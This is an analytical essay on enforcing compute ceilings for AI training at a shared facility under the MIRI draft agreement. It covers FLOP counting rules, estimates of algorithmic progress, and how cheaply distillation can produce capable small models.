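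Operators would need a shared register, or an applicant could take a model to a second facility and restart its compute count from zero. The MIRI draft offers a starting point, since the authority would receive reports of every run above 10^22 and could ask for the finished models. An operator can recognise an unmodified published model by comparing the files, but would find it harder to trace one that someone had adapted on unmonitored chips. The operator could borrow the idea behind the EU's fallback and assume that a model with no records has already used its whole allowance, though the applicant could still go back to the published original.

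A running total would do most harm to open-source communities, which improve models by building on one another's work. Once a line of models reached the limit, no one could train it further. A running total would also affect an organisation that only wanted to keep a model up to date. A yearly update of 20 billion tokens takes 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP on Llama 3.1 405B, so the operator would have to refuse the third update. DeepSeek-V3 uses far fewer parameters per token, so its updates could continue for 22 years.

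### One project under each rule

Suppose a health ministry wants to adapt DeepSeek-V3 to answer nurses' questions in the national language. It plans three jobs, each starting from the result of the last:

- continued pretraining on 300 billion tokens in the language, at 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP
- fine-tuning on 2 billion tokens of answered questions, at 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP
- reinforcement learning on diagnosis tasks, at 5 × 10^22 FLOP

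The jobs add up to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The ministry also expects to spend 10^23 on trial runs that it will delete.

| Unit | Limit | The ministry's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each job | 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 for the largest | Approves all three jobs |
| Project budget | 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^23 | Trial runs alone use up the budget |
| Share of the base | One third, or 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Approves all three, with room for nine times as much |
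| History total | 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Refuses even the first job |
| Running total of adaptation | 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Third job must shrink by a third |

The operator can use three of these units together for different purposes. A project budget in GPU-hours, large enough to cover the trial runs, would share the machines fairly among applicants. A cap on each job would let the operator stop one that ran far past its estimate. The running total would be the actual ceiling on how much compute the ministry could add to the model.

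Because the ministry would know the running total in advance, it could choose what to cut. It could reduce the reinforcement learning to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or keep it as planned and train on about 220 billion tokens of the language instead of 300 billion. Either way, the finished model would have used its whole allowance, so the operator would have to refuse if a neighbouring country with the same language wanted to train it further. The neighbour could use the model as it was or start again from DeepSeek-V3.

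## Which operations inside a job should count?

The ministry's plan included 5 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That figure could cover only the arithmetic that adjusts the model's parameters, or also the arithmetic that generates the attempts it learns from. A ceiling needs a rule for this and several similar cases, because applicants near the limit will otherwise choose whichever counting method gives the lowest total.

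The European Commission sets out counting rules in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, makes shorter recommendations in its *Issue Brief*. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want regulators to count much more, because they expect developers to exploit any narrow definition. All three documents deal with thresholds rather than ceilings.

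| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | Ignored | Ignored | No rule |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Discarded runs and searches over settings | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Generating private training data | Counted | No rule | Counted |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | Probably counted | No rule | Counted |
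| Training a teacher model | Left out | No explicit rule | Counted, unless the teacher is open |

The Commission's column applies to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", so a developer could count the compute used to generate data toward the higher threshold but not the lower one.

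The Commission expects to revise its list of exclusions as technology develops, and its AI Office has since answered frequently asked questions about the compute thresholds, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

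### Why the two estimates disagree

An operator can estimate a job's compute from its chip time or from the model's architecture, using the number of parameters and training tokens. The chip-based estimate includes everything the chips do, even work that doesn't improve the model. For example, developers often save memory by deleting intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward pass this way raises the arithmetic for each token from six operations per parameter to eight without making the finished model any better.

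Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the chip-based method to regulators, because it is simple and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design. Its weak point is utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum accepts chip time multiplied by peak speed as a rough estimate, but this overstates the compute by a factor of 2.5 for a job that reaches 40% utilisation.

A utilisation figure supplied by the applicant usually doesn't give the operator an independent check. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second, using the same formula of six operations per parameter. Multiplying chip time by that figure therefore just reproduces the architecture-based estimate, so the two will agree even if the applicant has misstated the number of tokens. The operator has to measure utilisation on the chips instead.

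The architecture-based estimate can also be too low. The simple formula omits most of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In a standard design, the missing work grows with the length of the text:

Missing work, as a share of the simple estimate ≈ tokens in the text / (12 × model width)

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. A 32-billion-parameter model might have a width of about 5,000. If its attempts run to 130,000 tokens, the true count is roughly three times the simple estimate.

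The European Commission's guidelines seem to contain a mistake. They treat the missing work as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the text, a test that every large language model passes. The scaling-law paper by Kaplan and others, which the guidelines cite, instead compares the text length with the model's width.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would use the geometric mean of the two. Averaging is reasonable for a threshold but risky for a ceiling, because an applicant could halve the average by understating the architecture-based estimate by a factor of four. An operator should find out why the estimates differ before approving the job.

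### Number formats and unused parameters

AI chips can work with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and halving the length roughly doubles their speed. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation once, whatever the format. That makes sense for a measure of capability, because Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

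The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. It doesn't give a conversion rate for training, but its measure of chip capacity weights operations by their length in bits. On that basis, 6 × 10^22 operations would count as follows:

- In 8-bit arithmetic, the equivalent is 3 × 10^22, so the actual figure of 6 × 10^22 applies.
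- In 32-bit arithmetic, the equivalent is 1.2 × 10^23, which is above the adaptation limit.

The rule rightly gives no discount for short number formats, but it penalises scientists who need the accuracy of long ones. Counting every operation once, whatever its format, would be just as strict on 8-bit training without penalising those scientists.

Some experimental models go further and store each parameter in a single bit, which lets them replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the formula's six operations per parameter to as few as 0.16, but they base that figure on energy use, not the number of operations. A facility that accepted it would let applicants train 38 times as much under the same ceiling. The facility should instead count the remaining additions like any other operation.

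Parameters that a model doesn't use for a given token are easier to handle, because the chips do no arithmetic on them. Counting them would multiply DeepSeek-V3's total by 18. The standards differ only on a finer kind of sparsity, in which developers set some of the active parameters to zero. Erben and colleagues leave out operations on zeros, while Casper and colleagues count them if the chip carries them out. In the pattern that Nvidia's chips support, half the parameters are zero, so the choice changes the count by at most a factor of two.

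### Failed runs and searches

Hardware failures waste little compute. During the training of Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by about 1%. An operator can count the lost work and allow a small margin for it.

Runs that a team chooses to discard matter much more because they can use most of a project's chip time, as they did in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum excludes them because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model. The Commission excludes compute that helps only by teaching people something. Casper and colleagues would count all of this compute, because a developer could otherwise label essential work as an experiment.

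A shared facility can address that concern more easily than a regulator can, because it holds the files. For example, when a team searches over settings, the operator can count only the trial that the team trains further, and add the other trials if the team trains that model on their outputs.

Casper and colleagues would exempt training that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that accounting rules don't discourage it. Erben and colleagues object that safety training is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. A ceiling doesn't need the exemption, because refusal training usually uses little enough compute to stay under it.

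### Generated training data

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so producing training data with a large model can easily take more compute than training a small model on it. Generating 100 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes 4.8 × 10^21. Under the MIRI draft, the training alone would need no approval, but generation and training together would come close to the adaptation limit.

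The European Commission would count the compute used to generate synthetic training data if the data is private. This includes discarded samples, so a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten must count all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

A developer could exploit that exemption by publishing its own generated data just before using it. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer released in, say, the six months before the project began.

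Erben and colleagues recommend leaving reusable generated data out of the count altogether. Such data can train many different models, much like human-written text, and an auditor can't reliably identify it. They also want to avoid treating a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute.

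For a shared facility, it is better not to count the compute used to generate training data. Applicants can generate data elsewhere and bring it in as files, so a rule that counted this compute would mostly burden people who declared it honestly. The operator should still ask which model generated the data, because the compute used to generate a dataset is a poor guide to how much another model can learn from it.

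### Attempts in reinforcement learning

Attempts are different because they depend on the model in training. Erben and colleagues count any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state, so attempts count under the second condition.

A rule that counted only updates to the model would leave out 99.8% of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017. The system learned by playing against itself, searching through possible future positions to choose each move. Choosing one move during training took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11.

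The Commission doesn't mention attempts, but its general rule for the higher threshold covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run but don't specify whether generation counts, although that could determine whether a job is legal.

Suppose a team uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model with 32 billion active parameters. The model generates 5 × 10^11 tokens in fairly short attempts, and the team trains it on all of them:

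- Training: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11 = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP
- Generation: 2 × 32 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11 = 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The job stays within the adaptation limit of 10^23 if the operator counts only training, but exceeds it if generation also counts. The team might also compare each attempt with a reference copy of the original model, or grade it with another model of the same size, and counting either would add a forward pass per attempt to the total. The chip-based estimates below leave out these two operations and assume 40% utilisation for training and 5% for generation.

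| What the operator counts | FLOP | Within 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9.6 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Training and generation | 1.28 × 10^23 | No |
| The same, plus a reference copy | 1.6 × 10^23 | No |
| The same, plus a grading model | 1.9 × 10^23 | No |
| Chip time for training and generation, converted at 40% utilisation | 3.5 × 10^23 | No |
| The same chip time at peak speed | 8.8 × 10^23 | No |

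The job takes about 247,000 H100-hours, nearly three quarters of them for generation. Its overall utilisation is about 15%, within the range that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning. Even so, the estimate that assumes peak speed is nearly seven times the number of operations the chips perform.

Small omissions also matter more under a ceiling. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the compute, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Generation would exceed both allowances because it makes up 25% of this job. But at 19% it would fall within the 20% allowance, and a job well over the limit could still pass.

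### A rule for before and during the job

The operator should count training and generation but leave out the reference copy and the grader. If reinforcement learning doesn't involve very long attempts, this comes to eight operations per active parameter for every token the model learns from, plus two for every token it generates and discards. Erben and colleagues would also count the reference copy and the grader. Leaving them out is simpler, and a reference copy mostly keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The applicant should have to name any grading model, because a strong grader can act as a teacher.

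The same rule should apply if the model writes its attempts first and the team trains on them in a later job. Otherwise the team could split the work into two jobs and describe the attempts as ordinary training data. If another site generates the attempts, as some sites did for Composer 2, the operator can count two operations per parameter for each token it receives, but it would have to rely on the applicant's records for attempts that the other site discarded.

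Before the job begins, only the architecture-based method gives a firm figure, because nobody knows what utilisation the chips will achieve. The application could follow the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend, with a separate calculation for each stage. It should give the number of active parameters, the numbers of tokens generated and learned from, the length of the texts and the number format.

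Once the job is running, chip time provides a check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total compute use is an upper bound on the compute used by any single job.

Jobs of up to 28,000 H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14,000 in 8-bit, can't exceed the adaptation limit, so the operator only needs to measure their H100-hours.

Larger jobs need closer attention. If the team in the example received 247,000 hours and used them all for training at 40% utilisation, it could perform 3.5 × 10^23 operations. The operator can make training on hours meant for generation much harder by requiring separate chips for each, as the Olmo 3 project already had, because chips that should be generating text at 5% utilisation would stand out if they ran at 40%. The operator could also compare the measured operations with the training program's token count, and stop the job when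 the count reached the limit.

Under this rule, the team would have to stop after about 3.9 × 10^11 tokens, 22% short of its plan.

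## How fast do better algorithms and data wear down a fixed ceiling?

However carefully an operator counts operations, the same number of them will train a better model in 2028 than in 2026, because developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains it through effective compute:

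Effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, the efficiency gain is 2, and a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method. More generally, suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold every year. After t years, a run at a fixed ceiling of C operations is worth:

C × r^t

At a threefold fall each year, a run at a ceiling of 10^24 would be worth 2.4 × 10^26 after five years.

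The ceiling would still slow AI down considerably. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5-fold), higher spending (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (threefold) to get growth in effective compute of about 11-fold a year. Under a ceiling, cheaper chips and bigger budgets can't make the largest lawful run any larger, so its effective compute would grow only about threefold a year, through better algorithms.

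How long a ceiling lasts therefore depends on r, and estimates of r range from less than 2 to 60.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model relating performance to parameters, training data and time. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most people round to three, as MIRI did when it chose its ceiling. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months. With newer data, the interval has widened to an annual fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

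*The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold a year, but for the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. That price fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after the researchers restricted the data to open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability* treats the two threefold figures as confirming each other. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), thinks the match is a coincidence. Byrnes argues that running costs fell mainly because developers distilled better and better large models into small ones, which would make the price figure weak evidence about training.

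Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated a gain of about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Ho and others estimated sixfold with their main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As a check, they also looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a middle value of about tenfold.

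The highest well-known estimate comes from Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher used models released between 2023 and 2025 and their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that compute fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores with the best data was about 60-fold.

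Two Alibaba models show where such numbers come from. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall 40-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it costs more to run despite being smaller.

Scher's overall estimate for the year ahead is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Ho reviewed all of this work in February 2026 and estimated tenfold, counting both pretraining and post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho added that this estimate might change from day to day.

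### Why the estimates are so far apart

The largest difference is between catching up with a known capability, which is what Scher measured, and reaching a new one. A developer who follows the leader knows the goal is achievable, may have read how someone achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A developer at the frontier has none of these advantages, so algorithmic progress there is probably slower. It is also harder to measure, because it requires estimating how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than it had at the time.

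Data are also scarce because many developers don't publish their training compute. The main calculation in *A Rosetta Stone* separates better methods from bigger runs by comparing models that differ in compute but not in method, and it had only 12 of these, all from Meta's Llama families. With so little data, a few unusual models can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 240-million-fold in a year.

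Scher's method is vulnerable to the same problem, and its results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on Scher's post blamed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, which makes the median the safer figure.

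Statistical models avoid some of these problems but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

All of these studies also measure capability with tests. Newer models are more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind, or to have seen the questions, and either would exaggerate progress. Scher's critic raised both points, but their forecasts were similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year later somebody would match its score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic expected 3 × 10^23. Both figures are well below MIRI's ceiling of 10^24.

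Ho also offers a comparison that needs few assumptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap implies an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

A tenfold efficiency gain each year seems too fast if it describes algorithms alone. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would have to be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't that different. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that better training data accounts for most of the improvement. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, expert-written examples and text generated by other models.

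*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) measured how much compute better recipes and datasets save. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth 12 times as much compute, and the same switch in recipes was worth 3.7 times as much. Both changes together were worth only about 15 times as much over the six years, or 1.57 times per year.

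Better data and better algorithms both get more capability out of the same ceiling, so an operator has little reason to care which one produced a gain. But the source affects how long the gains will continue. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from a fixed archive. Large models may also benefit less from careful selection, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. However, companies now spend billions of dollars on new data, and Patel and Han didn't test expert-written or synthetic text.

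### Gains that need large runs

The strongest reason to think a ceiling would last longer is that much of the measured progress may have depended on runs getting bigger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the LSTM, the standard design for language models until about 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The researchers trained both at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips.

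The Transformer was better at every size, and its lead grew with compute. At about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to reach the same prediction error. At 3 × 10^16, it needed 26 times as much. The researchers fitted a curve to each design, where the error is the part that more training could still remove:

- Transformer: error ∝ compute^(−0.093)
- LSTM: error ∝ compute^(−0.067)

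Together, these curves imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. At 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would be in the thousands.

A second change also mattered more at large scale. Until 2022, developers followed a scaling rule that led them to make large models too big and train them on too little text. Correcting the balance made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP, but it was equivalent to using nearly ten times as much compute in the largest runs that Gundlach and colleagues considered.

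Most of the other improvements tested were small. Reversing four of the Transformer's later refinements one at a time produced losses that multiply to 3.4-fold, but reversing all four together produced only a 1.3-fold loss, so multiplying separate gains exaggerates the total.

Their results add up to a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23-fold a year, with 89% of it from the changes that depend on scale. A later sensitivity analysis starts from a lower total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Varying the gap between the two curves by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

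Byrnes imagines that developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing else, but kept building larger models. The older way of measuring would still have shown progress every year, because each larger run would have gained more from that one switch. A compute ceiling would stop gains of this kind.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the argument to the MIRI draft. *On the Origin* implies a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did. The gain would have been only 155-fold if compute had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP, so efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would work better than MIRI assumed.

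Other evidence from small runs also points to slow progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses results from a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible. With the data held constant, the gain from 2019 to 2026 was about 1.6-fold a year, or 2.2-fold after a rough allowance for better data. Byrnes looked at nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000, and roughly attributes a factor of 5 to algorithms, a factor of 8 to data, and the rest to cheaper hardware and more efficient use of the chips. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP count, by a combined 1.7-fold a year.

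### Why 10^24 is not a small run

A run of 10^18 FLOP takes less than an hour on one H100. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a million times higher, and is also above the roughly 10^23 FLOP to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. A run that size already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. It would also benefit from any future idea that works at 10^24 FLOP, even one that doesn't work at 10^18. The ceiling would block only the gains that need still larger runs. Forethought is right that some gains need larger runs, but its comparison overstates how much the MIRI draft would slow progress.

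The two old changes are also a poor guide to future progress, because every developer has already made them. Only new ideas and better data can still improve models trained under a fixed ceiling. If future improvements resembled the four small refinements, the ceiling would hardly wear down, but another change as important as the Transformer could remove most of its value within a year or two.

Ho thinks scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 depends on extending the curves by a factor of 100,000. They also left out post-training, and Ho estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from using about ten times as much compute. In early 2026, Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which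 is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that three algorithmic improvements that don't depend on scale were together worth about a 3.5-fold increase in compute on a model of 165 million parameters. The Transformer and a few related advances were worth a 10- to 50-fold increase, but only with a lot of compute. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow progress without stopping it, and thinks the smaller gains will make compute thresholds increasingly hard to define.

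A ceiling could also slow the research itself. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and in the long run:

Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = constant × growth rate of compute for experiments

If compute for experiments stopped growing, each year's improvement would be smaller than the last. A per-run ceiling alone wouldn't have this effect, because researchers could run as many small experiments as they liked. The MIRI draft's limits on chips might have it if they also held down the total compute available for research.

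The model is based on the assumption that a lack of compute limits research more than a lack of researchers does. AI could change that by doing more of the research. METR (2026) notes many credible claims that AI is already speeding up algorithmic progress, but finds it hard to tell by how much. If it is, estimates based on past rates of progress are too low.

### When a run at the ceiling would match today's largest

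Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times the MIRI ceiling. Setting 10^24 × r^t equal to 5 × 10^26 gives:

t = log(500) / log(r)

The table also shows how long it would take for a run of 10^22 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unreported.

| Fall in compute per year | Basis | Years for a 10^24 run | Years for a 10^22 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach's contest data, for small models | 13 | 23 |
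| 2.23-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 7.7 | 13.5 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Ho's 80% interval for the yearly rate gives a range of 1.6 to 9 years for a run at the ceiling. Ho's best guess, tenfold a year, is the most reasonable single figure here because it includes post-training and draws on all the methods. The slowest rates in the table come from small models and omit post-training. *On the Origin* also omits post-training.

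These times assume that the yearly rate stays constant and is the same for small and large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that multiplying efficiency by compute works only if progress doesn't depend on scale. If new methods help a run of 5 × 10^26 more than one of 10^24, the smaller run will take longer to catch up than an estimate based on frontier models suggests. The times also assume that research continues as freely as before the agreement and that developers can still learn from stronger models.

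The largest run is not always a good measure of the best capability, either. On Scher's index, Grok 4 scored at least 65 in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 less than three months later with under a hundredth of the compute. Scher left Grok 4 out of the main analysis because its compute estimate was too uncertain, and similar scores on one index don't prove that two models are equally capable. Still, a run at the ceiling could match a particular model years before the table suggests if that model used its compute inefficiently.

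Matching an existing model would not by itself create the danger that MIRI fears, because the draft leaves existing models in use. The ceiling fails at its main purpose when a run below it produces a model considerably more capable than any existing one. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a 10^24 run would be equivalent to a hundred times Grok 4's compute after 4.7 years. At threefold a year, this would take 9.8 years. Scher's 60-fold rate can't be extended that far, because it describes developers catching up with existing models, and once they had caught up, they would have no stronger model to learn from.

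Runs of 10^22 raise a different problem because inspectors wouldn't be monitoring them. *The Closing Window* warns that if algorithms keep improving, developers could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. Lowering the ceiling at the shared facility wouldn't affect those clusters. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train such a model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

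## How far can distillation carry a small run?

A developer with access to a stronger model can use distillation to improve a smaller one without waiting for better algorithms. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a distilled 32-billion-parameter model that scored 73% on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. Its teacher, the far larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 80%. The distillation took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft.

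### What a student learns from

The simplest distillation uses only the teacher's final answers. The teacher's written reasoning is more useful, because the student also learns the steps. A developer who holds the teacher's parameters can go further and use its probabilities, meaning how likely the teacher rates every possible next token at each point in a text. If the next word is "Paris", the probabilities also show that "Lyon" would have been a more sensible mistake than "banana". (Researchers originally used the word "distillation" only for training on probabilities.)

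In each case the student benefits from computation that somebody else has already done. For example, a company may have run millions of attempts at mathematics problems to find out which lines of reasoning work, and the student trains only on the ones that do.

In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into DistilBERT, which had 40% fewer parameters and kept about 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests. Training DistilBERT took about 720 GPU-hours on older chips, or very roughly 10^20 FLOP. That was about 3% of the chip time Facebook had spent on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

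### Training on stored outputs

DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the total at around 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, one pass through that text takes:

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

At 40% utilisation that is about 540 H100-hours, which cost $800 to $1,600. DeepSeek may have repeated the data, but even three passes would stay well below 10^22.

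The s1 model needed even less. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues picked 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000, collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning on each, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it think longer.

| Model | FLOP for distillation | Share of 10^22 | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
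| s1, 32 billion parameters | 10^19 | 0.1% | 57% | 60% |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | 3.6 × 10^19 | 0.4% | 29% | 34% |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1.7% | 56% | 49% |
| R1 student, 14 billion | 3.4 × 10^20 | 3.4% | 70% | 59% |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 7.7 × 10^20 | 7.7% | 73% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | | | 80% | 72% |

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter model. After more than 10,000 steps it scored 47% on the AIME, far below the 73% that the same model reached by copying R1's reasoning.

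A thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics, so the base model probably had most of the knowledge already and learned how to use it from s1's data. The scores in the table also fall quickly as the student model gets smaller. A small run can therefore produce a capable model only if it starts from a good base model, but anyone can download one.

Such a job doesn't need a shared facility either. The MIRI draft would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, enough to train the largest R1 student in the table in about a day and a half.

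### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

The R1 students were adaptations. Developers also use distillation in pretraining, as Google did for some of its Gemma models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when this saves compute. Working mainly at Apple, they trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and had the students learn from the teachers' probabilities. They count the compute in three parts, which come to roughly:

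- training the student: 6 × student parameters × student tokens
- running the teacher on the student's text: 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
- training the teacher: 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

If a good teacher already exists, the student's developer doesn't have to use compute to train one. Distillation then gives a lower prediction error than ordinary pretraining with the same compute, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Above that amount, ordinary pretraining does at least as well. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary pretraining is always the better choice.

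A compute ceiling would keep runs small enough for distillation to have an advantage, so applicants to a shared facility would have more reason to distil than companies that can train as long as they like.

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher well. This depends on how much better the teacher is than the student at learning from text, and a large difference in parameters is only one possible cause of that gap. Some students also outperformed weak teachers. These results concern prediction error on web text, and reasoning ability may not follow the same curves.

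### Teachers that score the student's attempts

When a student model trained on its teacher's stored text makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that the text never covered. Since 2025 developers have increasingly addressed this problem with on-policy distillation. The student writes an attempt, the teacher computes a probability for every token in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This feedback is much more detailed than in reinforcement learning, which usually gives one score for a whole attempt.

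In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the method at Xiaomi to combine several specialist models into one. They made copies of a single fine-tuned model and trained each copy with reinforcement learning in one field: mathematics, following instructions, or software engineering. They then trained the original model on tasks from all three fields, with the matching specialist scoring each attempt.

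On a test of real software repairs, the original model scored 36% and the specialist 51%. The combined model, trained on scored attempts, reached 50%, while a model trained on the specialists' stored outputs reached 46%. Across the three fields, the combined model kept 94% of the specialists' gains and the model trained on stored outputs kept 82%. Xiaomi then used the scored-attempts method for the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, which matched or beat its specialists on five of seven tests.

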